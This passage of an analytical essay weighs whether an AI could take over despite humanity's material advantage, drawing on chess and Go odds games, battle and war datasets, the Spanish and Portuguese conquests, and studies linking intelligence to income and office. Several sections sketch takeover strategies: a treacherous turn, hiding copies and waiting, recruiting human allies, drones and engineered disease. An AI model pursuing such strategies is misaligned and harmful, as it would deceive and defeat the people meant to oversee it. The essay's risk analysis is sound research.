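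Nakamura also played the bots in 2025. Kaufman reports that he drew a match of very fast games at queen odds, lost 14–2 in blitz at knight odds and, to his surprise, lost 9½–4½ in blitz at rook odds. Other top-50 grandmasters did no better with the extra rook. In 59 mostly blitz games against such players, the rook-odds bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

So titotal's 90% applies mostly to Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that even an extra queen is not enough for many chess enthusiasts, especially in fast games. A year later, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with the queen-odds bot in blitz. The bots improved this much without extra pieces, which is a reason to be cautious about naming any amount of material as safe against every opponent.

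### Slow games and a prize

Fast games exaggerate a machine's advantage, because people with seconds left overlook simple threats. A better test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move against the bots. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the players sat together in a chess club, which made cheating difficult. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the bot started 31 games without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

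The humans had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. No one won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela typically reduced the deficit until one serious human error made the game close, then won through smaller errors. The players who won found clever ways to simplify into winning endgames.

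In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Each side had three minutes and no extra time per move, and the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong opponents. Kaufman then added one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, won 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second mattered a great deal.

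### What a missing rook costs

These results can be used to estimate roughly how many Elo points a rook is worth. In Jerusalem the rook-odds bot scored 22 out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 71% is about 155 points stronger than the opposition, so the bot performed at 2166 + 155 = 2321. If Leela with all its pieces is rated roughly 3549, titotal's figure for Stockfish, then playing without the rook lowered its performance by about 1,230 points.

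In the blitz games against top-50 grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2714, the bot scored 75%. That is a performance rating of 2909, 195 points above its opponents' average, so starting without the rook lowered its rating by only about 640 points. By the contest formula, losing the rook divided Leela's strength by more than 1,000 in slow games and by about 40 in blitz. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, and the main difference was how long the humans had to think. However, Leela Chess Zero notes that the bot also tends to perform better against stronger players, because it allows weaker ones early draws.

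Kaufman has estimated the rating at which a human would score 50% against the bots:

| Leela's handicap | Slow games (FIDE rating) | Blitz (Lichess rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2600 | 3200 |
| Rook | 2400 | 3050 |
| Two knights | about 2000 | no estimate |
| Queen for the opponent's knight | no estimate | 2800 |
| Queen | no estimate | 2550 |

The two columns use different scales, and at this level a Lichess blitz rating is nearly 300 points higher than a FIDE blitz rating. Most of the blitz estimates date from March 2025, when Carlsen's Lichess rating was 3131, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match at knight odds. The estimate for two knights is the least reliable because it rests on five games and Kaufman's guess that the young players in them were better than their ratings.

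The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because players blunder too easily at that speed. Kaufman replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that people should assume the bots' ratings are several hundred points lower at long time limits. Both arguments are reasonable. The slow results are the better guide to a takeover conflict that humans have months to think about, while the blitz results are more relevant to an attack on computer networks that unfolds in minutes.

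A piece is also worth more rating points to a stronger player. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says that he is rated about 2400 and breaks even when he gives a knight to students rated about 1800, so the knight is worth 600 points. An 1800 player can give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900, so its value falls to 400, then 300, then 200. For an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. At international master level it is worth about 1,000.

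Engines don't seem to follow this rule. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish play itself at 20 search depths and with 21 sets of missing pieces (including none). The weaker, shallower settings lost more Elo points from a missing piece than the deeper ones. Hintze suggests that this is partly because the deeper settings draw more games. His study has not been peer reviewed, and he warns that no engine plays like a human. Kaufman's rule comes from games between people, so it is probably the better guide to what people can do with an advantage.

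titotal's father could play without a queen and still beat titotal as a child, but Stockfish can't do the same against titotal as an adult. The size of humanity's lead in resources may therefore matter less than how well people would use it. Chess results can't settle whether humans are more like the child or the adult. One reply to titotal was that they are more like the child, since the real world has vastly more possible moves than chess and people handle it badly. An opposing view is that people are experts in at least some of the relevant contests, such as war and policing, because they have practised them against each other for thousands of years.

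Go suggests a smaller advantage for the machine. The weaker player gets extra stones on the board before play begins. KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs, and its main developer estimates that the very best professionals would need only about two extra stones for an even match at tournament speed. Weaker professionals, or people playing very fast, might need three or four. A professional game usually lasts more than 200 moves, so a two-stone head start is not large.

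But KataGo has had little training for this task. In some practice games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, which taught the program to look for positions where a weaker searcher goes wrong, but it never learned which mistakes humans tend to make. The developer thinks top human players would do better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker opponents, and that building a strong handicap bot should start with modelling human play. A Go program may therefore be able to overcome a handicap of more than two stones, just as a chess program could overcome more than titotal's games suggested.

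### How a conflict would differ from a game

A chess piece can't be bribed or persuaded to change sides. This favours the side with more pieces, so chess understates the chances of an AI that is good at winning people over. Material counts for less in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, because a captured piece joins the army that captured it. Kaufman compares queen odds in chess to a shogi handicap in which the stronger player gives up six of 20 pieces, including the rook and the bishop. An AI's helpers could also desert it, and one who went to the police might do it great harm. But nearly everyone starts on the human side, so humans have more to lose from defection.

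Both chess players know from the first move that they are opponents, whereas an AI could hide while it was weak. This would favour the AI until someone discovered it, at which point titotal imagines all the world's militaries combining against it.

The rules of chess also forbid inventing a new piece, whereas in a real conflict either side could develop new weapons or defences. This probably favours humans at first, because they own the laboratories and factories, except where an invention needs only software.

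Another difference is that an engine has to wait its turn, while a fast AI could take many actions before a committee of humans had finished discussing the first. This favours the AI, although any action that relied on physical machinery would be limited by the machinery's speed.

Other features of the games give the engines advantages that an AI would lack in a real conflict. Leela sees the whole board, knows the rules exactly and can calculate what each move does. Its odds bots had also played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. An AI planning a takeover would have incomplete information and could not rehearse the whole plan, which favours humans. It could still practise parts of the plan, such as hacking or persuasion, on many separate targets.

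The humans in these matches also play without help, and Kaufman withholds the prize from anyone he suspects of consulting an engine. Someone with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly win. Humans fighting a rogue AI could use other AI systems, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might, with enough resources, defeat a more intelligent one. Access to such help favours humans as long as the AI systems they rely on stay on their side.

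Chess handicaps are small compared with the one an AI might face. A queen is worth 9 of the 39 points of material a player starts with, or less than a quarter. An AI that began with some rented servers would have a tiny fraction of humanity's resources. A chess player can make up a deficit without capturing anything only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board and exchanging it for a queen, and the opponent can see the pawn coming and try to stop it.

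## Wars and conquests in which the smaller side won or lost

Wars include most of what chess leaves out, such as desertion, secrecy and new weapons, but skill is much harder to measure in war. Generals have no equivalent of Elo ratings, and nobody can rerun a battle with one side's forces reduced. Researchers have instead compared hundreds of battles and wars to see how well each side's material strength predicts the result.

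### Counting soldiers and counting money

The military analyst Stephen Biddle wrote in *Military Power* (2004) that standard measures of military capability, such as troops, population, economic output and military spending, are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real outcomes. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle found three kinds of theory about why armies win, based on numbers, technology or the way an army fights, and considered none of them proven. Nobody had found good evidence for Lanchester's laws or for the old rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender, and predictions based on skill and morale had also done poorly.

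Biddle's explanation centres on *force employment*, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. Since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that soldiers who cross open ground in a mass are likely to die. Good armies take cover, spread out, move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. A larger army that can't do this may lose its extra soldiers before they are any use. One consequence, according to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, is that the same new technology can have opposite effects depending on how the two sides fight.

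Force employment is the closest these studies come to measuring intelligence at work, but much of it is habit. To fight this way, an army needs years of drill and officers who let small units make their own decisions, and a brilliant newcomer with a plan would have neither.

The political scientist Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, argues that Biddle tested material strength unfairly. Biddle compared each side's resources with its casualty ratio, which shows how well its soldiers fight one for one. A country with a huge army has little reason to do well on that ratio. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, "but what happens when the eleventh Russian shows up?" In both world wars, Russia sent many men into battle without rifles because it had more men than equipment, and it was still dangerous after losing a great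 many of them.

Beckley's own test uses 381 battles fought since 1900, from a dataset that Biddle and Long corrected in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*. For each battle he divides the attacker's casualties by the defender's, and his main measure of material strength is income per head, not total size. Richer countries consistently did better, even when he allowed for troops, tanks, aircraft, artillery, education, religion and type of government. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, an attacker with four times the defender's income per head could expect about 43% fewer casualties for each one it inflicted than an attacker with the same income as the defender. By this measure, a fourfold lead in income per head less than doubles an army's effectiveness. The full model accounts for 46% of the variation between battles, and generalship, terrain and luck may explain much of the rest.

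One of Beckley's weaker results is that the attacker's share of the troops had no clear effect on the casualty ratio. Lanchester's square law predicts a large effect, because the bigger army loses fewer soldiers for each one it kills, while the linear law predicts none. The estimate is too imprecise to prove the linear law, but it gives no support to the idea that an outnumbered force needs to make up the square of the gap in numbers.

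It is hard to say whether income per head counts as skill or as material, and Beckley thinks it provides both. In 1850, India's economy was twice the size of Britain's, but Britain had four times the income per head and far better weapons and organisation. Rich countries can also afford to practise. Soviet tank crews lacked skill partly because the country was short of engines. The T-62's engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its tanks in storage and brought them out once or twice a year.

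This makes it difficult to estimate the value of intelligence from the record of wars. Average years of schooling is the only variable in Beckley's data that resembles intelligence at all, and it stopped mattering once he included income. But years of schooling are a poor guide to how clever the generals were, and an even poorer guide to an AI, which doesn't need tank engines to practise strategy and can copy what one instance has learned to all the others.

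Beckley's conclusion that a country can't simply buy military effectiveness is a better argument against takeover by an AI with a lot of money. In the mid-1930s, Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States. But it lacked the industry to keep up, and it entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft. Poor countries that buy modern tanks often lack the spare parts and mechanics to repair them. An AI that bought or stole tanks would have the same difficulty.

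### How often the weaker side wins

Casualty ratios don't determine who wins a war. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of lopsided wars between 1800 and 1998, and won more often as time went on. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong countries usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as lopsided if the stronger side's total was still at least five times the weaker side's.

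Arreguín-Toft's measure multiplies the ratio of the two sides' populations by the ratio of their armed forces, then halves the result. A country therefore qualifies as the stronger side if its population and armed forces are each a little over three times the size of its enemy's. In Vietnam, the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its forces, which gives a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. So the result doesn't mean that a country with a fifth of its enemy's strength, in the ordinary sense, has a 30% chance of victory.

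He explains the upsets by strategy. A *direct* approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an *indirect* one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For the weaker side, the indirect approach is guerrilla war. For the stronger side, it is what he calls barbarism, mostly systematic attacks on civilians. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. If they use different ones, the war drags on, and the stronger side's public or ruling elite may give up before its army has lost. Wars in which both sides used the same approach lasted 2.7 years on average, compared with 4.9 years when the approaches differed.

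A French Ministry of Defence (2013) reading note on Arreguín-Toft's later book, which extends the data to 2003, gives percentages and totals from which one can work out the number of wars in each group:

| Approaches of the two sides | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won or held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 116 | 35 |
| Different | 22 | 8 | 14 |

The weaker side won 64% of the time when the two sides' approaches differed and 23% when they did not. But the approaches differed in only 22 wars, and 35 of the 49 upsets happened in the other group, where the theory predicts that the stronger side will win. Those 35 include Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Japan was the weaker side by population and troop numbers, but this measure doesn't account for its forces being more modern than China's. Some of the upsets were probably won by smaller countries with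 better ships and guns, which is closer to Beckley's explanation than to cleverness overcoming a material disadvantage.

Arreguín-Toft himself says that relative material power alone explains most of the outcomes since 1800. His account of Vietnam also shows how little success the weaker side can have on the battlefield, even in a war it wins. American forces repeatedly destroyed large North Vietnamese units in open battle, and he judges that by 1969 they had defeated the North militarily. North Vietnam won by holding out for four more years, until the United States left because American opinion had turned against the war.

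An AI could try something similar by hiding copies of itself and waiting, but an AI takeover would differ from these wars in two ways. First, the weaker side in these wars was nearly always defending itself. By one count, it started only eleven of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's data. A guerrilla army wins when the invader goes home, but an AI would have to conquer the stronger side, and humans would have nowhere to withdraw to. Second, the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that strong countries lose small wars because their survival isn't at stake. This would hardly apply to people who understood that an AI was trying to take control of the world, though it might apply to people who doubted it.

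Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to help them, and a patient enemy can take these away. Between 1830 and 1859, the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus attacked Russian columns and vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. Russia eventually cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. The equivalent against an AI would be to replace or wipe every computer it might be using, which would be very expensive for the people doing it.

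### The wars that never happened

These percentages cover only actual wars, and weak countries often give in without fighting. Suppose strong neighbours threaten 100 weak countries. Eighty are on open plains, each with a 2% chance of winning, and surrender at once. The other 20 have mountains and a 30% chance each, so they fight. Historians will record 20 wars, of which the weaker side won six, and may conclude that weakness is only a moderate handicap. If all 100 had fought, the weaker side would have won seven or eight.

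Some studies find material strength useless, and by some counts the materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars. Beckley replies that countries tend to go to war when they are closely matched in some mixture of strength and resolve, so the wars that happen are the ones in which something made up for the weaker side's lack of material strength. The record therefore makes material strength look less important than it is.

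Governments aren't very good at judging their chances, however. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won over 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If weak countries often fight hopeless wars by mistake, the record is less distorted than the example of the mountains suggests, and a country's willingness to fight is poor evidence that it can win.

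Because of this selection, the 30% figure overstates the weaker side's chances and so understates the value of material resources. But a capable AI could also wait for a good moment, and if it judged its chances better than governments do, it would make only the promising attempts. Humans might then see no serious attempts for a long time, either because no AI could succeed or because one was waiting. An AI that judged its chances poorly would be easier to deal with, since it would probably try too early and reveal itself.

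### Tanks in Iraq and Ukraine

The resource argument mentions tanks, and one of the most famous tank battles was very one-sided. On 26 February 1991, during the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, an American cavalry troop with nine M1 tanks and about a dozen lighter fighting vehicles drove out of a sandstorm into positions held by Iraq's Republican Guard. The place had no name, so the battle is called 73 Easting, after a line on the map. In about 23 minutes the troop destroyed about 28 tanks, 16 personnel carriers and 30 trucks, and lost no vehicles.

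Beckley's account of the war shows that skill doesn't fully explain the American victory. Both sides had heavy tanks with large guns, and the American M1 and Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72 had entered production within ten years of each other. But American shells could go through a T-72 from as far as 3,700 metres, while Iraqi shells often failed to damage American tanks even from within 500 metres. Iraqi tanks would have done better with American crews, but their shells would still often have failed to go through the armour. The Americans also had thermal sights, which let them see targets through the blowing sand.

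The Iraqis did fight badly. They failed to get enough warning of the attack, and many crews were not ready to fire when it came. In Biddle's view, technology made such mistakes more damaging, because a thermal sight is most useful against an enemy who hasn't hidden properly. The nine tanks also had the support of navigation satellites, aircraft with ground-scanning radar and more than five weeks of bombing, all of which required a great deal of industry. These advantages multiplied one another, so no one can assign skill a fixed share of the result, such as 40%.

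Experts who had counted both armies' tanks did not foresee how unequal the fight would be. Beckley reports that the best forecast of American losses in the war was three times too high, the next best was six times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Anyone predicting how humans with a given number of tanks would do against a new kind of opponent should probably be less confident than those analysts were.

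In the war in Ukraine, both sides fly small drones carrying explosives into tanks. A pilot steers each drone from several kilometres away, using video from its camera. A simple drone of this type costs hundreds of dollars, while a modern tank costs millions. Suppose a drone costs $1,000, a tank costs $3 million and only one drone in 100 destroys a tank. The attacker then spends $100,000 on drones for each tank destroyed, a thirtieth of the tank's price.

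Small drones seriously weaken the argument that a genius is helpless in front of a tank, because the weapon needed to stop the tank may now fit in a backpack. They also make a pilot's knowledge of where the armour is thin much more valuable. But drones don't replace industry. Ukraine and Russia each need them in enormous numbers, along with batteries, motors, explosives, trained pilots and people to carry everything to the front. Each side also keeps changing its radios and jammers to stay ahead of the other, and crews have covered their tanks with nets and cages to protect them from drones.

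Experts have written off the tank before. After guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks in 1973, they widely compared tanks to the battleship and the cavalry horse, but tanks proved effective in the 1991 Gulf War. This matters for the resource argument because the value of a stock of weapons depends on what the other side can bring, and a cheap invention may remove much of that value within a few years. An AI might find such an invention, but drone warfare also shows that the side with more factories can copy a good idea quickly.

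Drones also matter to an AI because software can fly them directly, whereas a tank needs a crew inside it, at least for now. The AI would still need people to build and charge the drones and attach the explosives.

### Three small forces and two empires

None of these wars began with a side as small as an AI on a few rented servers. People who worry about AI takeover usually take their examples of such a small side from the early 16th century. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that the conquests by Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque are precedents for an AI takeover. He is responding to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined, which would require it to start with that much power or grow faster than everyone else for a while.

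Cortés left for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he met Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, in 1532. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* reports that Atahualpa had an army of some 40,000 nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards captured him in an ambush, accepted a huge ransom in gold and killed him anyway. They took Cuzco, the Inca capital, in 1533. Afonso usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, and within a few years he seized several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

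Kokotajlo thinks better technology and strategy explain these successes. He also sees Cortés and Pizarro as examples of what writers on AI risk call a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while weak and attacks once it can win. The capture of Atahualpa fits this well. He had forty thousand soldiers, but they were of little use because he didn't realise he was in a battle. Once the Spaniards held him, they could exploit his subjects' obedience to him, which gave them some control over far greater resources than they had brought.

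Historians give the conquerors less credit. Macmillan's textbook mentions their boldness, their guns and horses, and the divisions within both empires. Steel swords and armour also helped. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* adds smallpox, which killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and left its army much weaker. The Spaniards had brought the disease by accident, so it was neither a product of their intelligence nor a resource they could direct. Lanchester's equations don't cover smallpox or any other weapon that spreads by itself.

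Kokotajlo has two answers to the objection about disease. Smallpox didn't help Afonso, who fought people already familiar with the diseases of Europe and Asia. And even if Cortés and Pizarro couldn't have won without disease, Kokotajlo thinks his overall conclusion stands. The first answer is reasonable, but a critic replied that Afonso mostly took trading ports, not civilisations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Without Afonso, the argument has only two cases, and in both, disease was killing one side. The second answer is harder to accept, because if disease was necessary, the two conquests provide little evidence of what strategy and technology can do without it. The critic accepted that an AI might develop a disease that kills humans, but considered this a separate risk that doesn't depend on the conquerors as a precedent.

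### Whose army took Tenochtitlán?

A more serious objection is that Cortés depended on local allies. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him when he arrived and then joined him. By the final siege of Tenochtitlán, his local allies outnumbered the Spaniards by about a hundred to one. Describing the conquest as 600 men against an empire therefore leaves out nearly all of the army that won.

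Recruiting allies is itself a skill, and it is an example of conversion. The force on Cortés's side grew about a hundredfold in a little over two years. That is six or seven doublings, or one about every four months, much faster than any factory could have doubled its output at the time. A persuasive AI might grow its side in the same way, and it could talk to far more people at once than Cortés could.

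Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were already enemies when Cortés arrived. Tlaxcala had a large army that wanted to fight the Aztecs and lacked only a reason to think it could win. It also had its own leaders, who thought they were using the Spaniards. An AI would need to find human groups with something comparable to gain. Many rival governments, companies and armed movements might accept help from a very capable system without asking many questions. They wouldn't need to want an AI takeover, just as the Tlaxcalans weren't trying to found a Spanish colony.

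Three successes are also weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. Afonso himself attacked Aden in 1513 and failed. Even Cortés came close to disaster in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlán and killed hundreds of his men. The conquests prove that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, which is enough to refute the view Kokotajlo was attacking, but they don't show that such takeovers are likely.

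### Conquerors without bodies

An AI would lack the bodies and weapons that even the smallest of these expeditions had. Cortés's men had swords, horses and cannon from the first day, and could kill people who refused to cooperate. An AI that had not been given control of machines could make threats, but someone else would have to carry them out.

The conquerors also had a base that their victims couldn't reach. After the defeat of 1520, ships brought Cortés more men, horses and gunpowder from the Spanish islands in the Caribbean. The Aztecs had no way to attack Cuba, let alone Spain. An AI's base would be in its opponents' buildings and run on their electricity. It could spread copies to other countries, where a government might protect them or not know they were there, but its opponents could still reach those copies more easily than the Aztecs could reach Cuba.

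Their opponents' ignorance helped the Spaniards, though its effect is harder to assess. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured the Aztec ruler, while Atahualpa had no comparable report of events in Mexico. Humans today can warn one another within minutes, so the same trick would be unlikely to work on one government after another. But an AI trained on much of what people have written would know its opponents far better than Cortés knew the Aztecs, and people understand little of what happens inside such a system.

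Disease might favour an AI even more than it favoured the Spaniards, because they could still die of most infections and software can't catch them. But Cortés could live off the land with whoever survived, while an AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon stop working unless it already had machines to replace them.

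## Intelligence and power among people and institutions

There is no measure of Cortés's intelligence, but armies and schools have tested millions of other people, and researchers have compared their scores with their later income, wealth and positions of authority. If intelligence easily led to power, the people with the highest scores should have ended up in charge.

In an AI Impacts essay on gaps in the case for AI risk, Katja Grace argues that more intelligent people mostly haven't become much more powerful, and that intelligence "may not be an overwhelming advantage". People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, has no great influence on the world. Many people, such as writers and comedians, do well by displaying their intelligence,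 while the scientists and engineers who use theirs to make decisions less often become rich. Grace thinks that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why greater intelligence should eventually outweigh a lack of them.

Mensa is the weakest of these examples because people join it for company and puzzles. The claims about income and holding office are better, and large studies have tested both.

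### Test scores, pay and savings

Grace's income figures match those in *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (Ohio State University, 2007), which describes a study by Jay Zagorsky, a researcher at the university. He compared 7,403 Americans' scores on a military aptitude test with their finances in 2004, when most were in their forties. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $6,000 to $18,500 for 30 points.

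Macmillan's psychology textbook gives the correlation between score and income in this study as 0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the scores account for about 9% of the variation in income. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in income. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income* reports a stronger correlation of 0.46 for the same test, which still leaves 79% of the variation to other causes.

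*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Zagorsky suspects that people with high IQs save less of what they earn, though he can't explain why from his data. About 6% of those with an IQ above 125 had borrowed up to the limit on a credit card. These findings are evidence about what clever people do with their money, which may be very different from what they could do if they wanted power and saved every dollar for it.

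Family background also matters. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2006) combined studies that followed people over many years. Intelligence strongly predicted their education, occupation and income, but not overwhelmingly better than their school grades or their parents' social position did. Within the human range, then, starting with more resources seems to help about as much as starting with more intelligence.

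### Mayors, MPs and chief executives

Sweden is a good place to test the claim about elected representatives because its army used to give nearly every young man a cognitive test. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with lists of candidates for municipal and national office. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament (MPs) about 0.84. On the usual IQ scale, that is about 110 for mayors and 113 for MPs. The average MP's score is higher than the scores of about 80% of Swedish men.

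Grace's phrase "a slightly shifted curve" understates a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. But intelligence is clearly far from the only thing that counts. If Sweden chose its parliament by intelligence alone, the 349 members would be the highest scorers among its roughly seven million voters, and they would be about four standard deviations above average.

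Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, and this gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so family background explains only a minority of the difference. The army's psychologists scored leadership separately, based on an interview, and mayors were 0.70 standard deviations above average. University economists and political scientists did better than mayors on the cognitive test but had some of the lowest leadership scores. The interview partly measured abilities that count as intelligence as defined here, such as judging how to handle people, so the cognitive score alone probably understates how much intelligence helps a politician.

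The pattern is similar in business. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer report in *Are CEOs born leaders?* that the median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability and the top 0.1% for income. He was in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, interview score and height. But for every head of a large company, more than 100 men in management had a better combination than this median and never got such a job during the seven years of the study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of these chief executives' extra pay.

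Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability stopped rising above a wage of about €60,000 a year. The top 1% scored slightly worse than those just below them. Terviö (2023), in a preliminary draft titled *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau in Finland, where the link between ability and earnings grew stronger near the top. He calls the difference a mystery. Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners was only at about the 80th percentile on the army's test.

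Intelligence seems to matter more for invention. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the highest score for visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median. This supports the access argument, although an inventor's employer often owns the invention.

### A gap wider than any between people

People who expect a superintelligent AI to win against humans can accept all these findings and reply that humans are too similar in intelligence for the findings to matter. The studies cover only differences among humans, and an AI might be much further above the best human than the best human is above the average.

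The studies can't be extrapolated that far. In Zagorsky's data, each IQ point is associated with at most $616 more in income a year. At that rate, an AI with an IQ of 1,000 would earn at most about $554,000 a year more than an average person, or about as much as a successful American surgeon. This figure isn't credible, because an IQ score only shows where someone ranks among other people, and 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average.

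Grace answers that the human range is wide. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst. The gap between an amateur and someone moving at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses on a chess forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997. If humans were nearly identical in ability, programs should have passed through the human range much faster.

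This is a fair answer to the claim that all humans are practically equal, but practice explains much of the spread in chess, and a beginner may be as intelligent as a grandmaster. The dispute is also about how far the best humans can be surpassed, while Grace compares them with weaker players. By the ratings given earlier, Stockfish is about 700 points above Carlsen at chess. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in running a company or planning a war. Grace guesses that there is a lot in general, but little in some tasks, such as forecasting the weather further ahead.

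Competition may also cause studies of people to understate the value of intelligence. Millions of Americans have an IQ of 130 or more, and they compete for the same jobs, money and votes. An AI that was a better strategist than any human would have no human equals to compete with, though it might well have rivals among other AI systems.

### Humans, chimpanzees and shared knowledge

Comparing humans with chimpanzees seems to provide the wider gap in intelligence that studies of people lack. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, yet they survive only where humans leave them room. Grace notes that introductions to AI risk often begin with this comparison, arguing that humans triumphed over other species because they were more intelligent, so something still more intelligent would triumph over humans.

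She thinks this gets the cause wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of ordinary intelligence living today. Fetching a pot of water might take Alice a whole day, but Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between them and passed on what they learned. Bob also lives among far more people, who can coordinate through banks and the internet.

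The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, European explorers who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local people lived on, but didn't know all the steps needed to make it safe, and starved while eating it. Henrich also describes tests in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning by watching someone else.

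If Henrich and Grace are right, the chimpanzee comparison is evidence of what millions of cooperating people with a shared stock of knowledge can do to animals that have none. It is much weaker evidence about a single very intelligent newcomer, because one person left naked and alone among chimpanzees would not end up ruling them.

But chimpanzees have had millions of years to build up such a stock and haven't done it, largely because of how their brains work. The ability to learn from others is part of intelligence, so the two explanations overlap. An AI would also start with more knowledge than Alice did, because its developers train it on much of what Bob's society has written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. They may still lack the knowledge that people gain by copying colleagues or that is built into factory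 machines.

The collective account is a better objection to the idea that one AI could quickly invent weapons far ahead of everyone else's. Building the atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians, on the project. Grace therefore thinks people who expect such feats from an AI somewhat smarter than one person are wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Many of those 100,000 people were building and running factories, so extra thinkers could not have replaced them.

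Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the few best people in a field. If mathematical problems came in levels, and several people could solve level 9 but humanity as a whole couldn't solve level 10, the first AI to solve level 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician but would have overtaken all of society at mathematics. Finding a rare flaw in a computer system may be more like solving such a problem than like building a bomb.

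### Nations, and an AI that can be copied

In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average test score matters much more for its prosperity than a person's own score matters for theirs. One additional IQ point is associated with roughly 1% higher pay for an individual, while one additional point in a nation's average is associated with a difference in income several times as large. Jones suggests that groups with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and support better economic policies.

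He also points to work in which one mistake can ruin the product. If such a job has 20 steps, raising workers' accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises the share of jobs they finish successfully from 36% to 82%, so a small improvement in everyone's ability more than doubles what the group produces.

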